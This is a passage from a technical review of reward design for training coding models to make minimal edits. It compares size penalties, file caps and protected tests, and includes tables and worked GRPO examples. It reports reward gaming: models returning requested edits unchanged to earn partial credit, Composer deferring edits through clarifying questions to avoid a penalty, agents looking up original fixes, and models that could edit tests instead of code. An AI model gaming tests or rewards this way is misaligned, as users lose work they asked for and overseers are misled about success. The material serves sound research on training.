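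| RECAP | 38.1% | 2.9 | 47.6% | 2.7 |
| EA-GRPO | 53.3% | 3.7 | 59.3% | 3.5 |

EA-GRPO again made edits less than half the size of DPO's. Its pass rate was two or three points higher, a difference that could be due to chance. RECAP made the smallest edits, but its pass rates were about 12 to 15 points below EA-GRPO's. Shortening a finished patch can remove unnecessary changes, but it does little to fix a patch that missed the bug. The results of both studies favor reinforcement learning with a size penalty over DPO and rejection sampling, mainly because the edits are smaller.

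### Does restraint carry over to other languages?

A model's restraint in editing would be less useful if it appeared only on the language or kind of bug the model trained on. Ke and colleagues tested Python-trained models on Verilog and Verilog-trained models on Python. In these tests, the size penalty kept pass rates stable and raised the share of minimal correct repairs.

Over-editing also carries over from one programming language to another. After a model was trained on Python tests alone, with no Verilog, the share of its Verilog answers that were both correct and minimal fell from 36.4% to 10.9%. Among the Verilog repairs that passed, the minimal share fell from 64% to 22%.

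The Defects4J test by Zhu and colleagues was harder because it moved from injected Python bugs to real Java ones. Pass rates stayed near 7% for the 4B model and 15% for the 14B model, while excess edit distance fell by 47% for the 4B model (from 0.114 to 0.060) and by 30% for the 14B model (from 0.105 to 0.074).

Some of the restraint clearly carried over from Python to Java, and from injected bugs to ones that developers had introduced by accident. The reduction was smaller than on injected Python bugs, where training removed 73% of the 4B model's excess in the experiment with one error per program. The Java figures also cover only the few bugs that the models could repair, which were probably among the easiest. Both experiments concern edits within one function or method, so they don't test whether the restraint transfers to whole repositories.

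### A preference or a new skill?

Zhu and colleagues also asked how much of the model has to change for it to learn small edits. They repeated their training with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small adapter. The change to each weight matrix is the product of two thin matrices, and their shared dimension, called the rank, limits how complex the change can be. For a 2,500 × 2,500 matrix, an adapter of rank 64 has 320,000 parameters, about 5% of the original 6.25 million.

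At rank 64, the adapter nearly matched full training. The model passed 79.7% of the tasks with unseen bugs, with an excess of 0.051. Training all the weights gave 78.2% and 0.050. The adapter-trained model's LiveCodeBench score was almost the same as the untrained model's. The researchers conclude that minimal editing is largely a preference the model can learn rather than a new coding skill.

The results at lower ranks complicate this reading. The pass rate stopped improving at rank 16, but the excess kept falling, from 0.166 at rank 1 to 0.087 at rank 16 and 0.051 at rank 64. If restraint were only a simple preference, we might expect the smallest adapters to learn most of it. Developers also use LoRA to teach new skills, so its success here doesn't show that restraint is a simple preference.

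The prompt experiments are better evidence that models prefer larger edits, at least for large models. A model that halves its excess changes when asked must already be able to make smaller edits. Preference explains the small models' behavior less well, since Zhan and colleagues' 4B model changed 15 lines per bug even when told to edit minimally. It may have been unable to find the bugs, in which case training had to improve its ability to find them as well as change its preference.

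An adapter also has the practical advantage that developers can remove it. Zhong and colleagues, who used a rank-32 adapter, suggest unloading it when the model edits its own code. Developers could do the same for a refactoring request, where the user may want a broad rewrite. An instruction is just as easy to leave out, but a preference trained into all the weights affects every task.

### The missing comparison

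Neither comparison of training methods tests the best instruction against the penalty on the same model. Zhu and colleagues report no results for their 4B model with a preservation instruction and no training. Their separate experiments suggest the gap between the two approaches might be small. Asking for the smallest patch removed 72% of Qwen3-14B's excess, and in the experiment with one error per program, reinforcement learning removed 73% of the 4B model's excess. The models and the mix of bugs differ, so these figures don't show that the approaches are equally good, but they make the instruction a serious baseline.

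The models that respond best to instructions also have the least evidence. The largest model in the size-penalty experiments has 27 billion parameters, and the comparisons with DPO and rejection sampling go up to only 9 billion. The only results for frontier models come from prompting. The training comparisons also rely on injected bugs with small, known repairs.

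## Does the penalty teach a model to change too little?

A size penalty can make a model more reluctant to edit. This helps when a program is already correct, but it hurts when the model leaves out part of a change the user asked for, which is under-editing. Models trained with EA-GRPO returned correct programs unchanged more often, with no sign that they left more bugs unrepaired. When Olmo 3 7B, trained with a multiplied reward, was asked to edit functions, it returned a fifth of them unchanged, and all of these were failures.

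### Leaving correct code alone

Zhan and colleagues gave their models 1,512 correct programs and measured the no-op rate, the share of outputs that return the code unchanged. Their standard prompt called the program buggy and told the model to fix the bugs, so the right response was to ignore that claim. A second prompt asked the model to check for bugs first and return the code unchanged if there were none.

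| Model and prompt | Untrained | Tests only | EA-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, standard | 30.6% | 19.3% | 43.3% |
| 9B, standard | 36.6% | 30.7% | 47.0% |
| 27B, standard | 31.1% | 26.9% | 44.4% |
| 4B, check first | 68.3% | 51.4% | 57.0% |
| 9B, check first | 71.0% | 51.5% | 67.7% |
| 27B, check first | 75.5% | 67.9% | not reported |

With the standard prompt, training on tests alone lowered the no-op rate at every model size, while EA-GRPO raised it. The two rewards' no-op rates differed by 16 to 24 points. That is probably too much to be chance, since the standard deviation across three EA-GRPO training runs was 5.8 points at 4B and 2.7 at 9B.

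EA-GRPO never rewarded a model for returning a program unchanged, because every training program contained a bug. Even so, models that learn to make small edits apparently also learn to leave correct code alone. Across models of all three sizes, those with higher edit precision on broken code more often returned correct code unchanged (a correlation of 0.87).

The penalty looks less useful under the second prompt, which allowed for the possibility that the code was already correct. With that prompt, the untrained 4B and 9B models left correct code unchanged more often than the penalized models did. The untrained models could already recognize many correct programs and mainly needed a prompt that let them return those programs unchanged. Training only on broken programs may teach a model to treat code as buggy, and the size penalty seems to offset only part of that effect.

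An unchanged program also doesn't prove the model judged it correct. The models could reason for up to 16,384 tokens before answering. The 9B model trained on tests alone left 34% of programs unchanged when it reached that limit, but only 1% when it stopped earlier. The untrained 9B model showed the same pattern, at 55% and 18%. Some unchanged programs may come from a model that reached the limit while still looking for a bug. Zhan and colleagues don't give this breakdown for EA-GRPO.

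### Do the same models leave more bugs unrepaired?

If the penalty taught models to change too little, they would repair fewer bugs. Zhan and colleagues measured recall, the share of injected bugs that an edit repairs, by testing each repair separately. Recall was higher with EA-GRPO than with training on tests alone: 70.1% versus 60.1% for the 4B model, 76.0% versus 68.4% for the 9B model and 85.2% versus 71.0% for the 27B model.

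These figures probably exaggerate the gain. A program that passes its tests has repaired every injected bug, so recall should be at least as high as the pass rate. But the 27B model trained on tests alone had a pass rate of 76.3% and a recall of only 71.0%. The measure evidently misses some repairs made within broad rewrites, so it understates recall for the model that rewrites more. Even so, neither recall nor the small changes in pass rate suggest that EA-GRPO makes models leave single-line bugs in place. The no-op rate on broken programs would be more direct evidence, but the researchers don't report it.

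Rewarding the model during training for leaving correct programs unchanged had a much stronger effect, raising the no-op rate to 73.7% at 4B and 71.8% at 9B. However, these models had somewhat lower pass rates on broken programs than models trained on tests alone.

### When restraint extends to unfinished fixes

Tests of existing coding agents show why researchers need to measure both kinds of restraint. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave agents 200 real GitHub issues that developers had already fixed, so the right response was to leave the code alone. In another 150 cases, the repository contained a weaker model's failed fix, so the agent still had work to do. The researchers compared a plain description of the issue with a prompt that told the agent to reproduce the problem first, then either fix it or abstain.

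| Agent's model | No edit when already fixed (right), plain → abstain or fix | No edit after a failed fix (wrong), plain → abstain or fix |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65.0% → 80.5% | 70.7% → 81.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 60.5% → 88.5% | 77.3% → 93.6% |

The instruction made both models abstain more often, whether or not the issue had already been fixed. It did not lower the share of issues they resolved among those nobody had tried to fix, but it did harm where an earlier patch made the issue look finished. An evaluation with only the 200 fixed issues would have shown only a clear improvement.

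Fine-tuning can also teach a model to change too little. *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code* (2026) tests whether models can infer what a developer wants from edits to AI-written code. Models fine-tuned on real developer edits changed 1.5 lines unnecessarily on average, compared with 3.5 for frontier models. But they also too often left code that the developer had edited unchanged.

Neither experiment used a size penalty. They show that a model can become more restrained without getting better at judging when restraint is right.

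### Requested edits left undone

The clearest evidence of under-editing after training with a size penalty comes from Zhong and colleagues, who trained Olmo 3 7B to make requested changes to Rust functions. The trained model returned the function unchanged in 375 of 1,881 tasks (19.94%). None of these outputs can be correct, because the researchers had discarded every task whose original function already passed all the tests for the edited version.

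The reported build rates imply that the share of unchanged outputs ranged from 14% on functions written by Olmo 3.1 to 30% on functions written by Claude Haiku 4.5. All five models in the initial comparison had their lowest pass rates on Haiku's functions. This fits the researchers' explanation that the trained model leaves a function unchanged when it can't make the edit.

The untrained model also failed most of the 375 tasks. On average it passed about 13% of a task's tests, and a solved task counts as 100% in that average, so it solved at most about 13% of the tasks, or about 48. In most cases, then, the trained model made no attempt at a task that the untrained model had failed. Zhong and colleagues don't report how often the untrained model returned functions unchanged, so we can't tell how much of the 19.94% is due to training.

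Unchanged outputs also make the average edit look smaller. On functions by Qwen3.5, training cut the average edit from 413 characters to 233, but about 15% of the outputs changed nothing. Without them, the average would be about 275. The edits still shrank considerably, but unchanged outputs account for nearly a quarter of the reduction. Zhu and colleagues avoid this problem by averaging edit size only over repairs that pass, so failed outputs with no edits don't lower the average.

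The trained model also left some edits incomplete. Zhong and colleagues inspected tasks that only the untrained model had solved and found that the trained model often failed to apply a rename throughout the function. One task was to replace the error type `LexError` with `Reject` in the function `cooked_byte_string`. The untrained model replaced it in the return type and in the statement that returns the error. The trained model kept `LexError` and made an unneeded change to a list of characters that the function skips, which left a character literal unterminated.

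The researchers attribute these failures to the size penalty, which they say makes the model more likely to refuse edits that seem minor. They don't report how many renames the model missed. Their explanation is plausible, but confirming it would require a model trained on the execution score alone.

### What a model can earn by doing nothing

The multiplied reward from Zhong and colleagues shows how training could encourage under-editing. The figures below are calculated from their published formula, not measured in training.

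An unchanged function that builds and passes all its old tests earns about 0.6 in partial credit. A complete edit earns less than that once its relative magnitude exceeds about 2, which happens when it changes only about 1.4 times as many characters and lines as the developer's edit. An edit that passes only half of the new tests must be about as small as the developer's edit to earn 0.6.

A correct edit can exceed the limit even when every change in it is necessary, because the model and the developer edit different versions of the function. Suppose `LexError` appears on two lines of the developer's version and four lines of the model's. Each replacement changes seven characters, so the developer's edit has a magnitude of (14 + 1) × (2 + 1) = 45. The smallest complete rename in the model's version has a magnitude of (28 + 1) × (4 + 1) = 145, 3.2 times as large. That rename earns 0.48, less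 than the unchanged function could earn.

Doing nothing is an even better strategy when the model is unsure how to make the edit. Suppose an attempt either succeeds with an edit the size of the developer's and earns 0.75, or fails to build and earns nothing. The attempt earns more on average than the 0.6 for doing nothing only if it succeeds more than 80% of the time. Before training, Olmo 3 7B solved 16% of the evaluation tasks.

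GRPO can then strongly reinforce the unchanged answer. If seven of eight answers don't build and the eighth returns a working function unchanged, the eighth has an advantage of +2.65. If one of the seven is instead a complete edit with a reward of 0.75, that edit has an advantage of +1.97, but the unchanged function still has +1.46.

This incentive exists only when the unchanged function still builds. On the tasks where the trained model made no change, the original function built only 19% to 37% of the time, depending on which model had written it, and 32% overall. In the rest, the surrounding code had presumably changed so that the old function no longer fit, and leaving it unchanged earned zero. So the reward for making no change can't directly explain most of the 375 unchanged outputs. The model may have learned the habit on training tasks where it was rewarded and carried it over to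 others. But the build rates come from the evaluation tasks, so they don't show how often the habit was rewarded in training.

### Credit for tests that already passed

EA-GRPO, the method from Ke and colleagues, doesn't give a model an incentive to change too little, because any correct answer earns more than any incorrect one as long as the penalty coefficient β is below 1. Returning a broken program unchanged earns 0, the same as any other failure, so if all eight answers fail, the update doesn't favor one that changed nothing.

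With the subtracted penalty from Zhu and colleagues, an unchanged program also earns no more than any other failure, but it can score higher than a very large correct repair.

The difference suggests that developers should be careful about giving partial credit for tests the program already passed. This credit is meant to discourage edits that break existing behavior, but a model also earns it in full by changing nothing. Combined with a size penalty, it can make doing nothing one of the highest-scoring answers to a difficult task. The formula from Li and colleagues has a similar weakness.

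Reducing the partial credit may not be enough. In the group with seven failed builds, the unchanged function would still have an advantage of +2.65 if its reward were 0.06 instead of 0.6, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The incentive disappears in such a group only if the reward for an unchanged function is no higher than the reward for a failed build.

One way to do this is to give credit for building and for passing old tests only if the edit also passes at least one new test. Partial progress would still earn a reward, and breaking old tests would still reduce it. But an edit that builds and passes no new tests would earn nothing, so a weak model would have less to learn from.

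Another option would be to subtract the unchanged function's score from the score for working code, so that only improvements earn a reward. If the reward multiplies this difference by a score that favors small edits, the difference would need a minimum of zero. Otherwise, an edit that broke old tests could make the difference negative, and a large edit's low size score would shrink that negative value, so larger harmful edits would be penalized less than smaller ones. Zhong and colleagues did not test either change.

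## How can changes be limited when a task spans several files?

A developer can cap the number of files in a patch, penalize each file it touches, list the files the model may edit, protect the tests, or reward overlap with the files in the reference patch. Caps and per-file penalties are easy to compute, but with either one, an unfinished change can score higher than a complete one. The other limits require knowing which files matter. No published study appears to isolate the effect of a file-count term in reinforcement learning for code, so arguments for or against one rely on the formulas and related work.

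Stray edits become more common when a task involves several files. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often coding agents modified existing files without being asked to. When the open-source agent OpenHands ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate was 3.2% for tasks that asked it to complete a function and 12.5% for tasks that asked it to delete files or move functions between them. The rate rose from 0.2% to 21.5% with Qwen-Coder-30B and from 0.5% to 2.0% with GPT-5.

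### One signature change and four callers

Suppose that one file defines a function `send(message)` and four other files call it. The task is to add a required `timeout` argument and have each caller pass its own value, so the reference patch changes five files. The tests run all four callers but don't check which timeout they use. A model submits four patches:

- The complete patch changes the definition and all four callers.
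- The untidy patch does the same and also reformats three unrelated files.
- The shortcut gives `timeout` a default value and leaves the callers alone.
- The partial patch changes the definition and one caller, so the other three callers crash.

The table shows each patch's score under four rules. The cap gives 0 to any patch that touches more than two files. The per-file penalty subtracts 0.1 from a passing patch's score for each file after the first. The allowed list contains the five files in the reference patch, and a patch that edits any other file scores 0. The last rule multiplies the test result by file F1, which measures the overlap between the patch's files and the reference patch's files on a scale from 0 to 1.

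| Patch | Files | Tests | Two-file cap | Per-file penalty | Allowed list | Tests × file F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 5 | pass | 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| Untidy | 8 | pass | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.77 |
| Shortcut | 1 | pass | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Partial | 2 | fail | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the cap, only the shortcut gets a reward. GRPO would give it an advantage of +1.73 and give both the complete patch and the partial patch −0.58. If the tests did check the timeouts, the shortcut would also fail, every patch would get a reward of 0, and the model would learn nothing from the task. A cap works only if the developer knows the largest number of files that a correct solution needs. That number varies between tasks, and a cap of five would also allow a one-file repair to change four unrelated files.

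The per-file penalty ranks the complete patch above the untidy one, but it still ranks the shortcut first. A smaller penalty narrows the gap between the shortcut and the complete patch but doesn't change their order. When every answer in a group passes, GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the effect of the penalty's size, as it does for a penalty on lines. If the penalty exceeds 0.25 per file, the complete patch earns less than zero and ranks below the partial patch, which fails its tests.

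A limit on the total deduction would prevent that. In *Small Agents with Semantic Search*, Lasbordes, Sinha and colleagues (2026) use such a limit when penalizing the number of turns an agent takes. The first two turns are free, each further turn lowers the reward by 1%, and the reduction stops at 8%. Applied to files, this formula would give the complete patch 0.97, while the shortcut would still earn 1.

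Another option is to penalize only the files beyond those the task requires. With five files free, the complete patch earns 1 and the untidy patch earns 0.7. The developer could take the number of free files from a reference patch or from a tool that finds every caller of the function. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) makes a similar distinction when it labels agents' edits. It counts an edit as extra only if the edit has no counterpart in the human's change and the target function doesn't need it, so an import or new helper that the function uses is not extra.

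A budget can also grow during the task. *OPRD* (2026) trains coding agents with written reminders, including one to start with a single production file or function and expand only when the source code justifies it. In the example, finding the four callers would justify expanding to the other four files. The reminder works as a soft cap, but it is training guidance rather than a reward term.

A file count also doesn't measure how much changes inside each file. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) includes two kinds of overreach in its scoring guide: editing a single file but reformatting all of it, and making a dozen unrelated edits across a repository alongside a one-line fix. A per-file penalty would discourage only the second, so it would need to be combined with a line or token penalty.

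### Allowed lists

An allowed list requires more knowledge than a count because someone has to identify the right files before the model starts. It removes the incentive to leave out callers, since editing all five files isn't penalized, but it doesn't require the model to edit them, so the shortcut still gets the full score. The list also fails if a correct solution needs a file that the list's author didn't foresee.

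*AiXapply* (2026) uses a graded version of this idea within a single file. Its model inserts a given change into existing code, and the reward is:

reward = max(0, 1 − α × wrong lines inside the target region − β × changed lines outside it)

The two weights let the developer penalize stray changes more than mistakes in the intended place, which is the stated aim. The same formula could cover a repository if the allowed files were treated as the target region. However, it requires knowing the exact correct output, which is reasonable for inserting a finished change but not for resolving an open-ended issue.

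A list can also help a model find edits it would otherwise miss. In a pilot with 40 maintenance tasks, *Toward Bounding Coding-Agent Autonomy in Software Maintenance* (2026) compared an ordinary coding agent with one that was explicitly told the role of each relevant file or other artifact. Extra edits fell from 56 to 22, omitted edits fell from 62 to 34, and acceptable patches rose from 9 to 18. A cap on the number of files would probably not have reduced omissions. However, the study is small, and it tested an instruction rather than a reward.

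### Protected test files

A model that earns its reward by passing tests could change the tests instead of the program. Developers can prevent this by penalizing such edits or by discarding them before grading.

Both of these reward schemes score a prohibited edit lower than a failed attempt that follows the rules, but the gap varies. In *ExecCritic* (2026), a patch with a forbidden test modification earns 0, while a valid patch that fails the selected training test earns 0.1. The gap is wider in *Let Execution Do the Teaching* (2026), which gives −1 for a prohibited edit, −0.5 for code that doesn't compile and +1 for a full pass.

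*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) uses a fixed set of path patterns to discard changes to test files, test configuration, packaging and startup hooks, then applies the remaining patch to a fresh copy of the project for grading. Tampering with these files therefore doesn't raise the reward, but it isn't penalized either. The reward also measures progress from the repository's original state, so a patch that changes nothing gets zero. Without this baseline, partial credit can reward a model for doing nothing.

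Both approaches depend on no correct solution having to edit a protected file. In the *Verifier-Grounded* benchmark, none of the reference solutions edits one. In the `send` example, however, any existing test that calls the function directly must also be updated to pass the new argument. Grading with updated tests can avoid this conflict during training, but the model may then learn to leave outdated tests for the user to fix.

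### Overlap with the reference patch's files

File F1 combines two measures. Precision is the share of the model's files that are also in the reference patch, and recall is the share of the reference patch's files that the model included:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The untidy patch has a recall of 1 but a precision of 5/8, which gives 0.77. The shortcut has a precision of 1 but a recall of 1/5, which gives 0.33. Of the four rules in the table, only this one lowers the shortcut's reward for missing the callers.

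Researchers already use such scores in reinforcement learning, but for agents that only search a repository and submit a list of locations, without editing anything. *CodeScout* (Sutawika, Soni and colleagues, 2026) adds the F1 scores for files, modules and functions. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-grep and SWE-grep-mini* describes a reward that averages weighted F1 scores for files and lines.

Lasbordes and colleagues compare file F1 with F2, a variant that gives recall more weight. F2 would raise the untidy patch's overlap score to 0.89 and lower the shortcut's to 0.24. F2 suits a search agent, because the model that receives the agent's list of files can ignore an irrelevant one. Precision matters more for a patch, because a reviewer has to read every extra change.

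File F1, like a reward for textual similarity, gives too little credit to a correct repair that changes different files from the developer's. A new file is also hard to match, because the model can't reliably predict the name the developer chose. Partly for this reason, Sutawika and colleagues excluded from their training data any issue whose fix creates or deletes files.

When no reference patch exists, a search agent could supply the list of files that may be changed, but current small agents make too many mistakes for that list to be a strict limit. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 GitHub issues, the 1.7B model from Lasbordes and colleagues had a precision of 29.3% and a recall of 56.5% before training. Supervised training and reinforcement learning with file-level F1 as the reward raised these to 64.8% and 72.7%. Even the trained model's list would, on average, leave out more than a quarter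 of the files that the developers changed.

### What developers report using

The published rewards for agents that edit repositories mostly ignore the scope of a change. *Kimi-Dev* (2025) uses only a score of 0 or 1 for whether the final patch passes. Together AI describes a similar rule for its DeepSWE agent, which earns a positive reward if it submits an answer that passes all tests. Li and colleagues include diff size in their BOOSTAPR reward, but not the number of files.

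The nearest published case comes from a different team. Li, Long and colleagues (2025), in *BitsAI-Fix*, describe a system that ByteDance uses to repair lint errors, the problems that a code-scanning tool reports. The model writes each change as a search-and-replace patch, and the researchers expect one patch per error. They train it with GRPO on this reward:

reward = format score + 0.3 if the code compiles + 0.7 × correctness if the code compiles

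The format score is 0 for a single valid patch. It falls by 0.1 for each patch that has the wrong format or can't be applied, and by 0.1 for each redundant patch beyond the first. Correctness is 1 if the lint error disappears. For tasks collected from users, which come with an accepted fix, correctness is instead the similarity between the model's patch and that fix.

A successful repair in one patch earns 1, and the same repair with two redundant patches earns 0.8. Code that compiles but still has the lint error earns 0.3, so a successful repair would need more than seven redundant patches to score lower. Correctness therefore usually affects the reward more than the number of redundant patches does.

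However, this penalty counts patches, not files. Two patches may change the same file, and one patch may replace a single line or a hundred. The penalty also expects one patch per error, which suits local problems such as an unused import. If a lint rule required the signature change from the example, the complete repair would need five patches and earn 0.6, as it does under the per-file penalty. ByteDance's reported repair accuracy of about 85% is for the whole system, which also rescans each repair and retries failures, so it doesn't show what the penalty contributes.

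### Do penalties learned on single functions work in repositories?

Zhan and colleagues tested whether models trained on single-line bugs in single files edit less in full repositories. They ran their 9B models on SWE-bench Verified through SWE-agent, a program that lets a model search and edit a repository. They measured excess lines, the changed lines beyond the size of the reference patch, only on issues the model resolved.

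| 9B model | Issues resolved | Excess changed lines |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 25.9% | not given |
| GRPO, tests only | 28.1% | 58% |
| EA-GRPO | 27.1% | 37% |

The penalty still shortens edits, but by less than it did on single-line bugs. For a ten-line reference patch, these averages correspond to about 15.8 changed lines without the penalty and 13.7 with it, a reduction of 13%. On held-out single-line bugs, the same penalty had shortened the 9B model's edits by about 70%. The one-point difference in issues resolved is about five issues out of 500, which could easily be due to chance.

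The size comparison is uncertain because the two models may have resolved different issues. It also measures lines, so it doesn't show whether EA-GRPO touched fewer files. The researchers' own reward, which checks whether edits were needed, did better than EA-GRPO on both measures.

Test-only training doesn't always enlarge repository patches. In a 27B model, it reduced the excess in patch size from 62% to 47% and raised the share of issues resolved from 67.9% to 69.5%. But it also made the model more likely to damage a repository that needed no repair. When the researchers applied the reference patch before the agent started, the share of repositories the model broke was 11.0% before training and 13.1% after.

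### The final diff and the edits along the way

An agent may edit, run tests and edit again over many turns, but the final diff compares only the first and last states of the repository. Suppose an agent adds ten debugging lines to each of two files, finds the bug, removes those lines and changes three lines in a third file. The final diff shows three changed lines in one file, while adding up every edit gives 43 changed lines in three files.

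A penalty on the final diff lets the agent make temporary edits while debugging, whereas a penalty on every edit would discourage them. Do and colleagues similarly don't count temporary files that an agent removes before it finishes. But the final diff also omits reversed edits that a developer may want to prohibit, such as changes to a protected file, and it can't show effects outside the repository.

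Catching those requires a log of the whole run. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a monitor that records commands, network access and the files an agent opens and edits. Runs that match known shortcuts, such as looking up the original fix, are penalized. Across three versions of SWE-bench, the share of runs that passed while triggering the monitor fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share that passed without triggering it rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The team used the same monitor for the penalty and the evaluation, so these figures may miss shortcuts it doesn't detect. They did not penalize edit size, but a similar log could support a penalty on prohibited edits.

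A size penalty on the final diff also comes only at the end of a run, which makes it hard to tell which actions caused it. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes the same problem with success signals, which usually come only at the end of long action sequences. If an agent makes one unnecessary edit in a 40-turn run, ordinary GRPO lowers the advantage of every turn equally, including the turns that found the bug.

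One possible solution is to penalize each turn by how much it enlarges the diff and reward it equally for any reduction. In the debugging example, the penalties would be +20, −20 and +3, which add up to the final diff of three lines. A training method that assigns credit to individual turns could then discourage the turn that added unnecessary code. However, nobody knows during the run whether the patch will pass. Penalizing every run would again favor doing nothing, while penalizing only successful runs means waiting for the final test result before assigning the penalties.

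An agent can also avoid a penalty by not editing at all. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, based part of the reward for its Composer model on the edits the model made. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was editing less often and changed the reward.

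## Can a small diff still change behavior outside the task?

A small diff can change a program's behavior well beyond the task, and a size penalty may not prevent this because it counts edited text and does not measure what the edited program does. Among patches that pass their tests, smaller ones change outputs and side effects less often. But when researchers asked models to fix programs that were already correct, models trained with a size penalty broke slightly more of them than models trained on tests alone. Other studies have documented repairs that delete functionality and agents whose actions never appear in a diff. Those systems had no size penalty, so applying the findings to penalized models is an inference.

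### One default value and 13 callers

Suppose an online shop has a shared function that loads a customer's orders and leaves out cancelled ones by default. Thirteen functions call it, and all of them rely on that default. One of them lists the orders that the shop may have to refund:

```python
def load_orders(customer, include_cancelled=False):
    ...

def refundable_orders(customer):
    return [o for o in load_orders(customer) if o.paid]
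```

Suppose the task is to include cancelled orders in the refund list. The correct fix passes `include_cancelled=True` in the one call that fetches orders for that list. A model could instead change the parameter's shared default to `True`, which also passes the refund test. The function's other 12 callers would then receive cancelled orders too, and a revenue report would start counting cancelled sales.

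| Change | Lines changed | Tokens changed | Callers that behave differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the option in one call | 1 | 4 | 1, as intended |
| Change the shared default | 1 | 1 | 13 |
| Rename a local variable on 40 lines | 40 | 40 | 0 |

A line-count penalty is the same for both repairs. A token penalty is smaller for the harmful one, because it replaces a single value, while the right repair adds a comma, a name, an equals sign and a value. If a GRPO group contained four answers of each kind and all eight passed the tests, adding a token penalty would give the default changes an advantage of +1 and the right repairs −1. With the test reward alone, every advantage would be zero. The rename gets by far the largest token penalty of the three edits, although it wouldn't affect any caller.

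This example is an inference from the formulas. The training experiments could hardly have shown the problem, because most of their tasks are a single function or a short program with its own tests, with no other callers for an edit to affect. Zhu and colleagues also told the models in their main benchmark not to change the function's signature or default arguments. Their token distance covers only the function's body, so a changed default would not have counted as an edit.

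A very small edit can change a function's behavior. In the benchmark, the broken and working functions differ by an average of 1.6 token edits. In two of the 400 tasks, the injected error removed a call to `.copy()`. Without that call, a function can modify its caller's data instead of its own copy, so an edit inside one function can have effects outside it.

Tests caught all of these errors, but only because the researchers discarded any injected error that the tests missed. A size penalty also depends on the tests. It ranks passing patches by length, so it can favor a shorter patch that causes harm the tests miss.

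### Damage to programs that were already correct

The most direct evidence on penalized models comes from Zhan and colleagues, who also ran tests on every output for the 1,512 correct programs they used to measure no-op rates. The damage rate is the share of these programs for which the model's output fails the tests.

The standard prompt presented each program as buggy, while the "check first" prompt allowed the model to return it unchanged. Because an unchanged program still passes, the last two columns below show the damage rate divided by the share of programs the model edited.

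| Model and prompt | Damage, untrained | Damage, tests only | Damage, EA-GRPO | Edited programs that broke, tests only | Edited programs that broke, EA-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, standard | 19.3% | 17.8% | 18.8% | 22% | 33% |
| 9B, standard | 18.7% | 11.4% | 13.5% | 16% | 25% |
| 27B, standard | 15.5% | 12.6% | 16.6% | 17% | 30% |
| 4B, check first | 11.5% | 10.9% | 14.9% | 22% | 35% |
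| 9B, check first | 9.6% | 10.1% | 8.9% | 21% | 28% |

With the standard prompt, EA-GRPO had a higher damage rate than test-only training at every model size. Yet on buggy programs, the EA-GRPO models changed at most about a third as many lines. The contrast was clearest at 27B, where the model trained on tests alone edited about 1,105 of the correct programs and broke about 190, while the EA-GRPO model edited about 840 and broke about 250.

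Some of these differences could be due to chance. Zhan and colleagues report no spread across training runs for either method, but when they trained their own method three times, the damage rate had a standard deviation of 1.5 points at 4B and 0.9 at 9B. If the two methods in the table vary as much, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 2.1 points at 4B and 1.3 at 9B. The observed 1.0-point gap at 4B is therefore almost no evidence of a real difference, and the 2.1-point gap at 9B is only suggestive. The 4-point gap at 27B is about three times what sampling error alone would produce, but they trained only one 27B model with their own method, so the variation between runs at that size is unknown.

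The damage rate also depends on the prompt. When the prompt included an instruction to check for bugs first, the order at 9B reversed, with a rate of 8.9% for EA-GRPO and 10.1% for test-only training. The share of edited programs that broke was more consistent, and was higher for EA-GRPO in all five comparisons, by 7 to 13 points.

That share doesn't prove that the penalty makes edits more dangerous, because the two models edited different sets of programs. EA-GRPO may have taught the model to skip harmless edits, such as adding an input check, which would leave a higher proportion of harmful ones. The kind of edit may also matter. Rewriting a correct program from its description can produce another correct program, but changing a single comparison to fix a nonexistent bug will usually break something.

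Some of the damage may not come from edits. One of the 4B models that Zhan and colleagues trained with their own reward returned an empty answer for 6.7% of the correct programs, after its reasoning used up the available space. An empty answer presumably fails the tests and counts as damage. The researchers don't report this rate for EA-GRPO, and a similar rate could explain the whole gap at any of the three model sizes.

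EA-GRPO did not clearly increase damage compared with the untrained models. Its damage rate was lower at 4B and 9B and about one point higher at 27B. With the standard prompt, training on tests alone lowered the rate at every size, and adding the size penalty reversed some or all of that reduction. These results suggest that making edits much smaller did not make them less likely to break working code.

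Adding correct programs to the training data reduced damage more. The 4B and 9B models that Zhan and colleagues trained this way both had a damage rate of 7.9%. They broke fewer correct programs because they edited fewer of them, and they still broke 28% to 30% of the ones they edited.

### Large rewrites change behavior more often

The damage rate counts only changes that a test detects, so it may understate the damage from a model whose long rewrites change untested behavior. Zhu and colleagues partly address this gap, because they examined repairs that had passed the tests.

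They had GPT-5.5 draw up five categories of over-editing and apply them to 530 passing repairs with an excess edit distance of at least 0.5. A repair could fall into several categories:

- Defensive generalization (64.2%) adds broad validation, checks or fallbacks. In one case, the bug was in a single check on numeric data. GPT-5.5 also added JSON parsing, support for lists and single values, and new plot labels.
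- Data-flow rewrite (63.2%) solves the task again instead of repairing the existing solution. DeepSeek V3.2, for example, replaced a simple count of fruit with its own dictionaries and loops.
- Contract drift (34.7%) changes the function's outputs or side effects, or how it modifies data.
- Feature accretion (23.6%) adds extras such as plots and reports.
- Dependency fallback (3.2%) adds backup resources or hardcoded data, such as a built-in word list for when the usual one is unavailable.

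Contract drift is the closest category to a behavior change outside the task, but it probably doesn't cover every such change. The function that gained JSON parsing may now accept inputs it used to reject, which a caller could detect.

Zhu and colleagues then had GPT-5.5 label all 8,195 passing repairs, including the small ones. The label shares for the high-excess repairs differed slightly from those in the first round.

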